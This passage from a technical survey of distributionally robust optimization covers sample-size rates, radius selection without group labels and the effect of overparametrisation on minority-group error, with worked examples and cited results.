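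Duchi and Namkoong prove how quickly the worst-case loss computed from a sample approaches its population value. They assume that every loss lies between 0 and some number $M$, and that the power $k$ of the divergence is greater than 1 and finite. For a fixed radius, the error then shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, at the rate

$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}$$

The rate is the usual $n^{-1/2}$ both for $k=4$, where $k_*$ is 4/3, and for $k=2$, where $k_*$ is 2. For $k=1.5$, $k_*$ is 3 and the rate slows to $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four times. For $k=1.1$, it would take about 2,000 times as much.

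If the class of models is not too large, the same rate bounds the gap between the fitted model's population worst-case loss and the lowest achievable. When a change in the coefficients changes the loss by at most a proportional amount, the bound also grows with the square root of the number of coefficients. Squared error again requires bounded data and coefficients to meet this condition.

The constants in the bound are very loose. No error can exceed $M$, but with a chi-squared radius of 4.5, the 90% guarantee for a single model stays above $M$ until the sample reaches about 1.5 million cases. The bound is therefore useful for comparing divergences but not for planning a study.

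For classification error, Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, also work out the effect of the radius. To get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest worst-case error rate, the number of cases must grow in proportion to

$$\max\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2},\;\frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\epsilon^{\max(k_*,2)}}\right)$$

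up to logarithmic factors. With the chi-squared divergence and a radius above 1, doubling the radius doubles the data required. With $k=1.5$ it quadruples them once the radius is large enough to matter. As the radius shrinks to zero, the formula returns to the ordinary requirement of $1/\epsilon^2$. Duchi and Namkoong's constant instead grows without limit there, which Aigner-Horev and colleagues trace to the method of proof.

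Robustness requires more data even when a perfect classifier exists. At a chi-squared radius of 4.5, the ordinary error rate must be below about one in 90,000 to keep the worst-case error rate below 1%, because the worst-case weights can concentrate on the few mistakes.

### What a rare large loss can hide

No estimator can avoid the slower rates. Suppose the loss is always 0 in one population, while in another it is $M$ with probability $p=1/(2n)$ and 0 otherwise. At least half the time, a sample of $n$ cases from the second population contains no large loss and looks exactly like a sample from the first. Any estimator must give the same answer for both samples, so for at least one of the populations it is wrong by at least half the difference between their worst-case losses, with probability at least one quarter.

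For ordinary average loss this hardly matters, because the two averages differ by only $M/(2n)$. But the worst-case weights magnify a rare loss. When $p$ is small, they raise its probability to roughly

$$\big(k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\,p^{1/k_*}$$

Substituting $p=1/(2n)$ gives an unavoidable error of order $n^{-1/k_*}$ from the rare loss. The larger of this error and the usual sampling error, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$, determines the rate. The sampling error is larger when $k$ is above 2, and the rare-loss error is larger when $k$ is below 2. Duchi and Namkoong prove matching lower bounds for both estimating and minimising the worst-case loss.

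The table applies this to 1,000 cases and a loss of $M$ that occurs once in 2,000 cases. Each uncertainty set is just large enough to put all the weight on a group that makes up 10% of the population.

| Uncertainty set | Worst-case average loss | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.05% of $M$ | 4 times |
| CVaR at level 0.1 | 0.5% of $M$ | 4 times |
| $k=4$ | 1.9% of $M$ | 4 times |
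| $k=2$ (chi-squared) | 6.8% of $M$ | 4 times |
| $k=1.5$ | 14% of $M$ | 8 times |

In 61% of samples this size, the large loss does not appear and the analyst computes a worst-case loss of zero. All four robust sets cover the same 10% group, so choosing CVaR or a high power reduces this risk without giving up that coverage.

*Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with $\phi$-divergences* (Li, 2026) extends the argument to other divergences. The amount of data needed depends on how fast $f(t)/t$ grows as the likelihood ratio $t$ increases, since this determines how much putting heavy weight on a rare case adds to the divergence. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence it grows only logarithmically, so the data requirement rises exponentially with the precision. At a radius of 1, just large enough to include a group with 37% of the population, Li's lower bound is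 about 2,000 cases for an error below 5% of $M$ and about 600,000 for an error below 2.5%.

For total variation and the Hellinger distance, $f(t)/t$ stays bounded, and no sample size is enough for every population. A total variation ball that allows absolute changes in weight totaling 0.2 can put a tenth of the total weight on a loss that occurs once in a million cases, even if the sample contains no evidence of that loss.

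### Confidence regions and lost precision

These are results for the least favourable population at each sample size. For one fixed population, Duchi and Namkoong show that the robust coefficients can settle down at the usual rate. Let $\theta_\rho$ be the population solution for a given radius and $L^*$ the worst-case likelihood ratio at that solution. Under their conditions,

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta_\rho)\;\to\;N\big(0,\;V\,\mathrm{Cov}(L^*\nabla\ell)\,V\big)$$

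where $V$ is the block for the coefficients in the inverse of the dual objective's matrix of second derivatives. An analyst can estimate both factors from the sample and so compute standard errors and confidence regions for the robust coefficients.

The result requires a unique solution, a smooth and strictly curved dual objective near it, and a loss with finite moments up to order $2k_*$. For squared error and the chi-squared divergence, the moment condition requires the prediction error to have a finite eighth moment. If the errors follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the worst-case loss is finite but the theorem does not apply. The confidence region is for $\theta_\rho$, which may differ from the minimax fit. In the two-group example without noise, with a radius of 4.5, the region surrounds a fit 35% of the way from the majority's coefficients to the minority's,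 however large the sample.

When one coefficient vector is right for everyone, the robust fit estimates the same coefficients as least squares but can be less precise. Duchi and Namkoong do not work out how much less precise, but a standard large-sample calculation gives the answer when the noise is normal and independent of the inputs.

| Robust setting | Cases needed to match the precision of least squares |
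|---|---|
| Chi-squared, radius 0.01 | 1.04 times as many |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.1 | 1.2 times |
| Chi-squared, radius 1 | 1.7 times |
| Chi-squared, radius 4.5 | 2.8 times |
| CVaR at level 0.1 | 2.3 times |
| CVaR at level 0.01 | 12 times |

The robust fit loses precision because large errors are pure noise when the model is right for everyone, yet it gives the noisiest outcomes the most influence. Least squares weights all cases equally, which is the best choice for normal noise. The loss is much larger when the noise has heavier tails. With Laplace (double exponential) noise, a radius of 1 requires 7.6 times as many cases as least squares for the same precision. With uniform noise, the robust fit is more precise. A radius of 0.4 then matches the precision of least squares with fewer than half the cases, because the largest errors are the most informative about where the centre lies.

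Lower precision does not necessarily make predictions much worse. Estimating $d$ coefficients from $n$ cases by least squares adds about $\sigma^2d/n$ to the expected squared error, or $0.005\sigma^2$ with five coefficients and 1,000 cases. The robust fit adds $0.014\sigma^2$ at a radius of 4.5 with normal noise. The difference matters when there are only a few cases per coefficient.

### Marginal DRO and the number of inputs

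Marginal DRO avoids chasing noisy outcomes by averaging losses over people with similar inputs, but it needs enough such people. Duchi and colleagues prove that the error of their estimator shrinks at least as fast as

$$n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}$$

where $d>1$ is the number of inputs and $p$, between 1 and 2, is the power to which the objective raises the excess losses. They assume bounded data and losses that change at a limited rate with the inputs. Even at $p=2$, the best case, halving this bound takes eight times as much data with two inputs and 2,048 times as much with ten. The proof relies on how quickly a sample fills the space of inputs. A smaller $p$ brings the objective closer to the CVaR of the expected loss but slows the rate further.

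The sample objective might understate the upper bound on a model's worst-case loss, but only by an amount of order $n^{-1/4}$, however many input variables there are. This is the error that matters most for safety. The slow rate applies only to overstating the bound. Collecting several outcomes for each input helps even more. With $n$ different inputs and $m$ outcomes for each, the error is of order $1/\sqrt{\min(m,n)}$, so in a dataset of 1,000 sentences with ten annotators each, the number of annotators would limit the accuracy.

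Duchi and colleagues tested marginal DRO with 1, 10 and 50 input variables, drawn from uniform distributions because these fill space most slowly. They measured expected loss over the worst 5% of inputs. With up to ten variables, marginal DRO was substantially better than joint DRO and ERM from about 500 cases. With 50 variables, it converged more slowly and did worse than joint DRO at the smallest sample size, but it beat both alternatives beyond 1,000 cases. Such an improvement would have been imperceptible at a rate of $n^{-1/51}$.

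The test was favourable in one respect, because the researchers chose the smoothness constant using 1,000 held-out inputs with 100 outcomes each, far more information than the training data contained. An analyst with one outcome per person could not choose it as reliably, although the method works with a wide range of values.

### Estimating the frontier from two labelled samples

With group labels, an analyst no longer has to infer group membership from large losses, but must still estimate the frontier between the two groups' errors from data. Fallah and colleagues study how precisely an analyst can estimate a chosen point on that frontier. Let $w$ be the weight on the minority's loss, so that the target minimises $(1-w)R_{\text{maj}}+wR_{\text{min}}$. The samples contain $n_{\text{maj}}$ majority cases and $n_{\text{min}}$ minority cases, and both groups have the same noise variance $\sigma^2$.

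Suppose first that the analyst knows each group's input covariance, perhaps from a census. The best method fits least squares separately to each group, then combines the coefficients using the known covariances. Fallah and colleagues prove that no other method has a lower worst-case expected error, and that knowing more about the inputs than their covariances would not help. In regression with one group, even knowing the covariance does not help. The covariances matter here because the target is a weighted average of two coefficient vectors, and the weights depend on the covariances.

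If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance $v_g$ in group $g$, the expected excess of the weighted loss over its minimum is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\sigma^2d}{(1-w)v_{\text{maj}}+w\,v_{\text{min}}}\left[\frac{(1-w)^2v_{\text{maj}}}{n_{\text{maj}}}+\frac{w^2v_{\text{min}}}{n_{\text{min}}}\right]$$

Fallah and colleagues call this the variance term. With equal input variances, 900 majority cases and 100 minority cases, the bracket divided by the common variance is 0.0010 at $w=0.1$, the ERM target, and 0.0028 at $w=0.5$, the minimax target. Equal weighting makes estimation error almost three times as large. Unlimited majority data would lower the minimax figure only to 0.0025, because the minority term does not depend on $n_{\text{maj}}$. Adding 100 minority cases instead would lower it to 0.0015.

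Usually the covariances are unknown too. Weighted least squares on the pooled sample is then as good as any method, up to a constant factor, but its error has an additional bias term. Even an analyst who knew both groups' coefficients exactly would not know how to average them without the covariances. For normal inputs with variance 1, the bias term is approximately

$$w^2(1-w)^2(d+1)D^2\left(\frac1{n_{\text{maj}}}+\frac1{n_{\text{min}}}\right)$$

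This term is zero when the groups need the same coefficients and grows with the squared distance $D^2$ between their coefficients. In the running simulation, where the noise variance is 0.01 and $D^2$ is 0.81, it is about 30 times the variance term at $w=0.5$. Adding records with inputs and group labels but no outcomes would reduce it, because a covariance depends only on the inputs.

When the covariances are known, estimation error raises each group's expected loss in proportion to its input variance, so a group with four times the variance has four times the increase. The sample sizes do not affect this ratio, but a small minority sample makes the shared coefficients less accurate for every group.

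That is the average over many samples. In any one large sample, each group has a nearly even chance of a lower loss than at the true target, but the two groups cannot both have a lower loss. In the running simulation with 1,000 cases, sampling error raises the average loss under ERM by only about 0.0002, while the minority's loss typically varies by about 0.02 in either direction.

When the covariances are unknown, the bias also shifts expected loss from one group to the other. This shift may help or harm the minority. The bound on its size is larger for the group with the smaller weight, and at $w=0.1$ it is nine times as large for the minority as for the majority.

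### How to divide a sampling budget

If the total number of cases is fixed, the variance term is smallest when

$$\frac{n_{\text{min}}}{n_{\text{maj}}}=\frac{w\sqrt{v_{\text{min}}}}{(1-w)\sqrt{v_{\text{maj}}}}$$

Fallah and colleagues compare this with Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule for surveys, which takes more respondents from larger and more variable strata. For the minimax target with equal input variances, the rule takes 500 of 1,000 cases from each group, which cuts the variance term by 64% compared with a 900 to 100 split. If the minority's inputs have four times the variance, two thirds of the cases should come from the minority.

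Equal sample sizes minimize the bias term, whatever the weights. The further apart the groups' coefficients are, the closer the best split is to half and half. In the running simulation, minimizing the sum of the two terms gives a best minority share of about 43%, even for the ERM target, which gives the minority's loss a weight of only 10%. If the noise variance were as large as $D^2$, the best share would be about 14%. The analyst must still weight the groups by $w$ when fitting, because otherwise the sampling plan would change the target.

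### More minority records or a larger radius

When an analyst fits by ERM without group weights, extra minority records move the fit by raising the minority share of the sample. Suppose the sample has 900 majority and 100 minority cases with equal input variances. Adding 200 minority records raises their share to 25% and moves the fit from $t=0.1$ to $t=0.25$. Without noise, a chi-squared radius of 0.1 moves it equally far. Matching the fit at a radius of 4.5 takes about 385 extra minority records in total, and reaching the minimax fit takes 800. Doubling the whole sample in its original proportions leaves the fit at $t=0.1$.

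Adding minority records and using robust weights give the same tradeoff between majority and minority error, so for a given fit the majority's loss is the same. Adding records is more reliable because noise unrelated to the inputs doesn't change how far the records move the fit, but it does change how far robust weights move it. CVaR at level 0.1 moves the fit as far as adding about 220 minority records would when there is no noise, but only as far as adding about 60 would when both groups have noise variance $D^2$. The extra records also make the coefficients more precise, whereas a larger radius reduces the effective sample size.

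Collecting minority records requires a way to find members of the group, such as a clinic or region where they are common. If the people recruited differ from the rest of the hidden group, the fit moves towards the wrong coefficients. A larger radius requires no recruitment and is often the only option when nobody knows who is in the group. But an analyst who can label even 100 minority cases can set the weights directly. If those cases stay out of the fitting, the analyst can also use them to measure the minority's loss, which no choice of radius makes possible, with a standard error of about 14% when prediction errors are normal.

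## Choosing the radius without group labels

Analysts usually set a tuning constant by fitting the model at several values and keeping the one with the lowest average loss on held-out data. For the radius, this method tends to select ERM, which already minimises average loss. In the two-group example, every radius above zero raises the average loss, so with enough held-out data this method selects zero. The minority's loss would be a better guide, but the analyst cannot measure it without group labels.

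### When average loss decides

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, tried this on two real datasets, using a Kullback-Leibler penalty in place of a fixed radius. The first task was to choose a portfolio of ten assets using only 50 months of returns. Even with so little data, every amount of robustness lowered the estimated average utility, so the rule chose none. The second was a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, where the rule chose a small amount of robustness and the average log-likelihood improved by 1.1%. Gotoh and colleagues prove that such gains come from sampling error and disappear as the sample grows, so the rule is less likely to choose any robustness when there is more data.

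Classifiers have the same problem. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary model, then trains a second with extra weight on the cases the first got wrong. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tests it on four datasets. With overall validation accuracy as the criterion, the method beat ERM only on handwritten digits, the simplest task. It did much better with subgroup labels in the validation data, but the results depended heavily on which subgroups those labels described.

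Researchers often avoid this problem by using group labels to choose the final model. Every model compared in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) was selected this way, including those trained without group labels. Published results for "label-free" methods can therefore be better than an analyst with no group labels could expect.

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) replaces the search over candidate values with a nested problem. The inner part fits the model, and the outer part adjusts the robustness settings to lower the worst-group loss on validation data. The paper proves guarantees comparable to those of an exhaustive search, with less computation. But the outer part still requires the group label of each validation case, even in the version for training data that mostly lack labels.

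### A radius for sampling error and a radius for shift

Part of the literature does have a principled formula for the radius, but it answers a different question. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, want an upper confidence bound on the lowest average loss that any model could achieve in the population. They show that the minimum of the robust objective is such a bound if the radius is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution divided by $n$. For a 95% bound the quantile is 2.71. With the factor of one half in the chi-squared divergence, the radius is

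$$\rho_n=\frac{2.71}{2n}$$

and the worst case is approximately the mean loss plus $1.645\,s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. This is the familiar one-sided confidence limit for a mean.

With 1,000 cases the radius is 0.00135. In the two-group example, this moves the fit from $t=0.10$ to about 0.13 and lowers the minority's loss from $0.81D^2$ to $0.76D^2$. With 100,000 cases the minority's loss stays at about $0.81D^2$, because the radius covers only sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. A fixed radius of 0.1 lowers the minority's loss to $0.56D^2$ at any sample size.

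Newer formulas for the radius often have the same purpose. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a radius large enough to cover the errors in an estimated distribution, which also shrinks to zero as the data grow. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that DRO with such a radius protects against overfitting but not against substantial shifts.

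For a fixed radius, they bound the excess loss in the population where the model will be used. As the radius grows, one part of the bound falls because the uncertainty set gets closer to that population, and another part rises because hedging distorts the fit. The best radius depends on how far this population is from the training population, which cannot be determined from the training data. Their rules for setting the radius therefore require outside information about the size or direction of the shift. They work with Wasserstein balls, but with reweighting, too, the radius has to be set using something other than the average loss on the training population.

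### Guessing the smallest group worth protecting

An analyst can supply that information by guessing the smallest share $\alpha$ of the population that deserves protection as a group. The analyst then uses $\alpha$ as the CVaR level, or chooses a radius large enough to cover every group of that size. The guess might come from a census, or from a policy that no group above 5% of customers should be badly served.

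The guess will usually be wrong. The table shows the effects in the noiseless two-group example, where the minority's true share is 10%. Losses are in units of $D^2$.

| Guessed share ($\alpha$) | CVaR fit ($t$) | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

If the guessed minority share is twice the true share, minority loss falls by about half as much as it would with the correct guess. The guarantee also weakens. If losses cannot be negative, a group half as large as the guess can have an expected loss of up to twice the CVaR, and a group a tenth as large can have one of up to ten times the CVaR.

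Duchi and colleagues simulated a noisy majority and a noiseless minority to test the effect of guessing the minority's share wrongly. The true share was 15%, but they trained every robust model with $\alpha=0.3$. They measured the expected loss over the worst-off inputs, varying the fraction of the population these inputs made up. At every fraction, marginal DRO stayed within 1.2 times the loss of an oracle that knew the groups. ERM and joint DRO had much higher losses in the tails. In another test, they trained with $\alpha=0.15$ and evaluated on the worst 5%. Only the version of marginal DRO that squares the excess losses gave reasonable models, probably because squaring puts more weight on the worst inputs.

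This result is encouraging, but the test favored marginal DRO because the sign of one input identified the minority exactly. In the two-group example, marginal DRO would return the ERM fit whatever guess it was given.

### Splitting the held-out data by outcome

Duchi and Namkoong propose a rule that needs no guess about size. They call it YSplit, and it uses ranges of the outcome as stand-ins for the unknown groups:

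1. Sort the training cases by outcome and cut them into five groups of equal size.
2. Hold out 20% of each group and pool the rest for training.
3. Fit a model for every candidate radius and power.
4. Compute each model's average loss on each of the five held-out sets, and keep the model whose highest loss is lowest.

They chose five groups because that number worked consistently across their settings. In the two-group simulation, YSplit lowered the minority's loss while reducing average accuracy very little. It also balanced the two losses in the simulation with a continuum of groups, although they describe its choice as "somewhat conservative".

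A large-sample calculation explains the first result. The minority's outcomes vary less than the majority's, so they cluster in the middle. Minority cases make up about 13% of the middle fifth but only 6% of the top and bottom fifths. Under ERM the middle fifth has the highest loss, about $0.11D^2$. Moving the fit towards the minority reduces that loss but raises the loss in the top and bottom fifths, because those cases come mostly from the majority and have large inputs. The losses are equal at about $t=0.2$, where the minority's loss is $0.64D^2$ and the average is $0.10D^2$. A chi-squared radius of about 0.03 gives this fit.

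So the rule works here because the two groups' outcomes have different spreads. Suppose instead that the minority's coefficients were $(1,-1)$ and the majority's stayed at $(1,1)$. The outcomes would then have the same distribution in both groups, and the minority would make up a tenth of every fifth. Without noise, the loss in each fifth is lowest at the ERM fit, so YSplit would choose a radius of zero. Yet the groups' coefficients are further apart than before, and ERM leaves this minority with an expected squared error of 3.24, almost five times as high as in the original example.

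Noise can also distort the rule's choice. The cases with the highest outcomes tend to have positive noise, so a model with exaggerated coefficients predicts them better than the true model does. With 1,000 cases, each of the five held-out sets contains only 40, and its average squared error has a standard error of about 22% even if the prediction errors are normal. Duchi and Namkoong say that the rule is a heuristic and adds no guarantee beyond that of the chosen uncertainty set.

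### Tuning on a group that is easier to find

Sometimes the analyst can get a small sample from a group that differs from the average, even if it isn't the worst-served group. Duchi and Namkoong tested this in the simulation with a continuum of groups, where the worst-served group has $G=0$. They drew 100 cases with $G=0.5$, computed each candidate model's loss on them and kept the one with the lowest loss. That model did well on the worst-served group and lost little average accuracy, although the tuning group was far from the worst-served one.

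The choice of $G=0.5$ for the tuning group was lucky. Least squares lies at the mean value of 0.6, and the minimax fit lies at 0.5, halfway between the extremes. The minimax fit is therefore the best model for the tuning group, so the candidate that predicts this group best is also the one closest to minimax. Tuning on a group with $G=0.55$ would have selected a fit halfway between least squares and minimax, and tuning on one with $G=0.7$ would have selected least squares.

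The rule worked here because the coefficients of the $G=0.5$ group differ from the average in the same direction as those of the neglected group. Duchi and Namkoong describe the rule as suited to data from a worse-than-average group, but under least squares this group's loss is only $0.01D^2$ above the noise, compared with an average of $0.09D^2$. A group with a high loss for another reason, such as noisier outcomes or coefficients on the opposite side of the average, could lead to the wrong radius. An analyst who has never identified the neglected group can't easily check whether the two groups' coefficients differ from the average in the same direction.

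The sample of 100 was large enough because the simulation has very little noise. If the noise variance were $D^2$, the expected difference in loss between the least squares and minimax fits would be about half its standard error, and the choice between them would be close to random.

### Tuning on estimated groups

Recent work more often estimates the groups from the inputs or from a model's internal representation of them. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tunes its group-based comparison methods on worst-group validation accuracy, using clusters where the true groups are missing. Even worst-group accuracy may not distinguish between candidate values. When the researchers tried six values of one constant in their own method on Adult, a census dataset, worst-group accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage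 points across the six, while the spread around each figure was more than one point. They picked one value and used it on every dataset.

A medical study provides more direct evidence that an imperfect stand-in can help. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), an automatic search found a subgroup on which a model performed badly. Many patients in the subgroup had pacemakers, but it missed some pacemaker cases and included patients without pacemakers. The researchers trained and tuned group DRO using only this subgroup, and used the pacemaker labels only for the final test. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in each class) on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. In the two-group example, clustering on the inputs could not produce such an improvement.

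Any worst-group criterion is also noisier than an average over all the data. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which compares tuning criteria for models that serve several groups, recommends tuning on the worst-group loss only when there is plenty of validation data. With little data, tuning on the overall loss was often more reliable. This is a problem for rare groups, which usually have small samples, because the overall loss favours ERM.

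### Plotting average loss against spread

In the remaining approach, a person chooses the radius from a graph. Gotoh and colleagues make the graph using the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by resampling the original data. They draw $n$ cases with replacement, fit a model at every candidate radius (or penalty strength), and compute the mean and variance of each model's loss on the original data. They repeat this many times and average the means and variances for each radius. They then add the variance of the means across repetitions to the average variance, and plot the average mean loss against this total variance for each radius.

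On the breast cancer data, the setting with the best average also cut the variance by 33%. Doubling the robustness cut it by almost 40%, with about the same average as the ordinary fit. In the portfolio problem, choosing by average utility alone had led to no robustness, but one setting cut the variance by 42% while lowering expected utility by 0.07%. Uncertainty sets based on the usual confidence levels of 90%, 95% or 99% were very conservative in that problem. Gotoh and colleagues see no reason why such levels should suit a particular dataset or objective.

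In the two-group example the plot would look like this, relative to ERM and ignoring noise:

| Fit ($t$) | Rise in average loss | Fall in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 11% | 21% |
| 0.30 | 44% | 36% |
| 0.35 | 69% | 39% |

Most people would stop between 0.2 and 0.3, since the last step gains very little. The plot is also useful when no robust correction is needed. If one set of coefficients is right for everyone and the noise is normal, all the robust fits nearly coincide and the curve shrinks almost to a point.

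However, a long curve doesn't prove that a neglected group exists, because skewed noise can produce one as well. The plot also can't show who benefits from a larger radius.

### How much a minority case should count

Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice of divergence and radius an important open question. Part of it is statistical, and better proxies for the hidden groups would help with that part. Full group labels would let us measure the exact tradeoff between average and minority loss, but somebody would still have to decide how much average error to accept for a given gain for the minority.

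One way to make that decision explicit is to limit how much the average loss may rise. In the two-group example, a 10% limit allows the fit to move to $t=0.195$, which lowers the minority's loss from $0.81D^2$ to $0.65D^2$. A 50% limit allows $t=0.31$ and a minority loss of $0.47D^2$. Held-out data without group labels are enough to check the limit, since it concerns only the average, but measuring the minority's gain requires labels.

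Each fit also implies a weight for each person. An error on a minority case counts 2.25 times as much as the same error on a majority case at $t=0.2$, about 3.9 times as much at $t=0.3$, and nine times as much at the minimax fit. Gotoh and colleagues say that no point on their own frontier is the "correct" one, because the choice depends on the decision-maker and the context. For a hidden subgroup, the choice depends on which of these multiples the people responsible for the model are willing to defend.

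## Models flexible enough to fit every training point

In the earlier sections, no choice of coefficients could predict every training case perfectly, so lowering some losses meant raising others. An overparametrised model, which has more coefficients than training cases, can usually interpolate the data, meaning that it brings every training loss to zero. The average loss is then zero however the cases are weighted. ERM, CVaR, chi-squared DRO and group DRO therefore have the same minimisers, the models that fit every training case, and the radius makes no difference. These models still make errors on new cases, and the errors can be much larger for one group than for another, but the training losses can no longer be used to detect this.

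### Two records and three coefficients

Suppose record A has inputs $(1,1,0)$ and outcome 3, and record B has inputs $(1,0,1)$ and outcome 0. The records share the first input, and each of the other two inputs is nonzero for only one record. A model with only the first coefficient predicts the same value for both records, and the weights on the records determine where that value falls between 0 and 3. With all three coefficients, many models fit both records exactly, including $(0,3,0)$ and $(3,0,-3)$. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients and in this example is $(1,2,-1)$.

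Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients, shows what happens to the weights. Minimising $\sum_i q_i(y_i-\theta^\top x_i)^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ gives

$$\theta_\lambda=X^\top\big(XX^\top+\lambda Q^{-1}\big)^{-1}y$$

where $X$ has one row of inputs per case and $Q$ is the diagonal matrix of weights. The weights enter only through the term $\lambda Q^{-1}$. If the rows of $X$ are linearly independent and every weight is positive, this term vanishes as the penalty $\lambda$ goes to zero, leaving the minimum-norm solution. The table shows the prediction for a new case with inputs $(1,0,0)$.

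| Model | A 0.9, B 0.1 | Equal weights | A 0.1, B 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient, no penalty | 2.70 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Three coefficients, $\lambda=0.9$ | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Three coefficients, $\lambda=0.009$ | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Three coefficients, no penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, a record with a weight of one in a million affects the fit as much as any other record. Changing its weight changes the fit only if the new weight is exactly zero, which is the same as deleting the record.

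*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument from fixed weights to weights that change during training, as they do in DRO. With squared error, each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the coefficients. If training starts from zero, the coefficients are therefore always a combination of those inputs. Only one such combination fits every training point, so the weights affect the path training takes but not the coefficients it reaches.

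This proof requires linearly independent inputs and a training loss that goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues show that the loss goes to zero if the steps are small and every weight settles at a positive value. CVaR may not meet the condition on the weights, because it gives no weight to cases whose loss is below its threshold. But if its training losses all go to zero anyway, it ends at the same solution as ERM.

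A similar result holds for neural networks with very wide layers. Such a network changes so little during training that it behaves like a linear model with a huge number of fixed features. After long training from the same starting point, the reweighted network and the ERM network make nearly the same predictions, and the difference vanishes as the width grows. In classification with logistic loss, by contrast, the loss never quite reaches zero and the coefficients keep growing. For linear classifiers, though, the direction of the coefficients still doesn't depend on the weights given to the training points.

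### Group DRO in large neural networks

Researchers saw the problem in practice before this theory explained it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained large networks by ERM and by group DRO on three classification tasks, with group labels for every training case. In Waterbirds, the network classifies the bird in a photograph as a waterbird or a landbird. The smallest group, waterbirds against a land background, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the CelebA hair-colour task, the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the network classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in the training data often contain words such as "never", so pairs that break this pattern are easy to misclassify.

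The table gives accuracy on the worst-served group in the test data.

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on coefficients | ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

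With standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of the training cases correctly, even in the worst group. Group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was no higher than ERM's on CelebA, slightly higher on MultiNLI, and 17 percentage points higher on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that group DRO did no better than ERM in this setting. The theorem about wide networks does not rule out the Waterbirds gain, since it covers the limit of infinite width and endless training.

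ERM and group DRO performed differently once a strong penalty or early stopping kept the networks from fitting every training point. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM correctly classified 36% of the worst group's training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Group DRO's average test accuracy was at most about three percentage points lower than ERM's. The strong penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

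### Minority error as the model grows

The number of coefficients affects minority error even when the weights do not. In the running simulation, 10% of cases have coefficients $(1,0.1)$ and the rest $(1,1)$. Suppose an analyst adds irrelevant standard normal inputs until there are $\gamma$ coefficients per case, with $\gamma>1$, and takes the minimum-norm fit. A large-sample calculation gives the minority's expected loss above the noise as

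$$\|\theta_{\text{min}}\|^2\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big)+D^2\left[\frac{(1-p)^2}{\gamma}+\frac{p(1-p)}{\gamma-1}\right]+\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}$$

The first term arises because $n$ cases provide information about only $n$ directions in coefficient space, and the minimum-norm fit is zero in the others. The bracket contains the majority's pull on the fit and the extra scatter from mixing two groups. The last term is ordinary noise. Swapping the groups' coefficients and shares gives the majority's loss. The first two rows of the table have fewer coefficients than cases and use the corresponding formula.

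| Coefficients per case ($\gamma$) | Minority loss above noise | Majority loss above noise |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| 1.1 | 1.52 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.62 |

Both losses peak near $\gamma=1$, where a model can only just fit every case and often needs very large coefficients to do so. As $\gamma$ increases further, the fitted coefficients shrink towards zero for both groups. A fit of exactly zero would give losses of 1.01 for the minority and 2.00 for the majority. The majority already has the higher loss at two coefficients per case, because its true coefficients are larger and shrinking them adds more error. Reweighting the training cases would not change the last three rows, as long as every weight is positive.

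Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analyse the same linear model in an appendix. (Their printed formula for $\gamma>1$ wrongly gives the majority's pull as $2D^2/\gamma$ instead of $D^2/\gamma$ when there is no minority.) They consider this model a poor guide to neural networks because adding coefficients means adding inputs. Their main results concern random-feature regression, which keeps the inputs fixed, passes them through many random non-linear functions and fits one coefficient to each function's output. Both groups have the same input distribution but different coefficients. The numbers of inputs, cases and features grow in proportion, and the fit is again the minimum-norm one.

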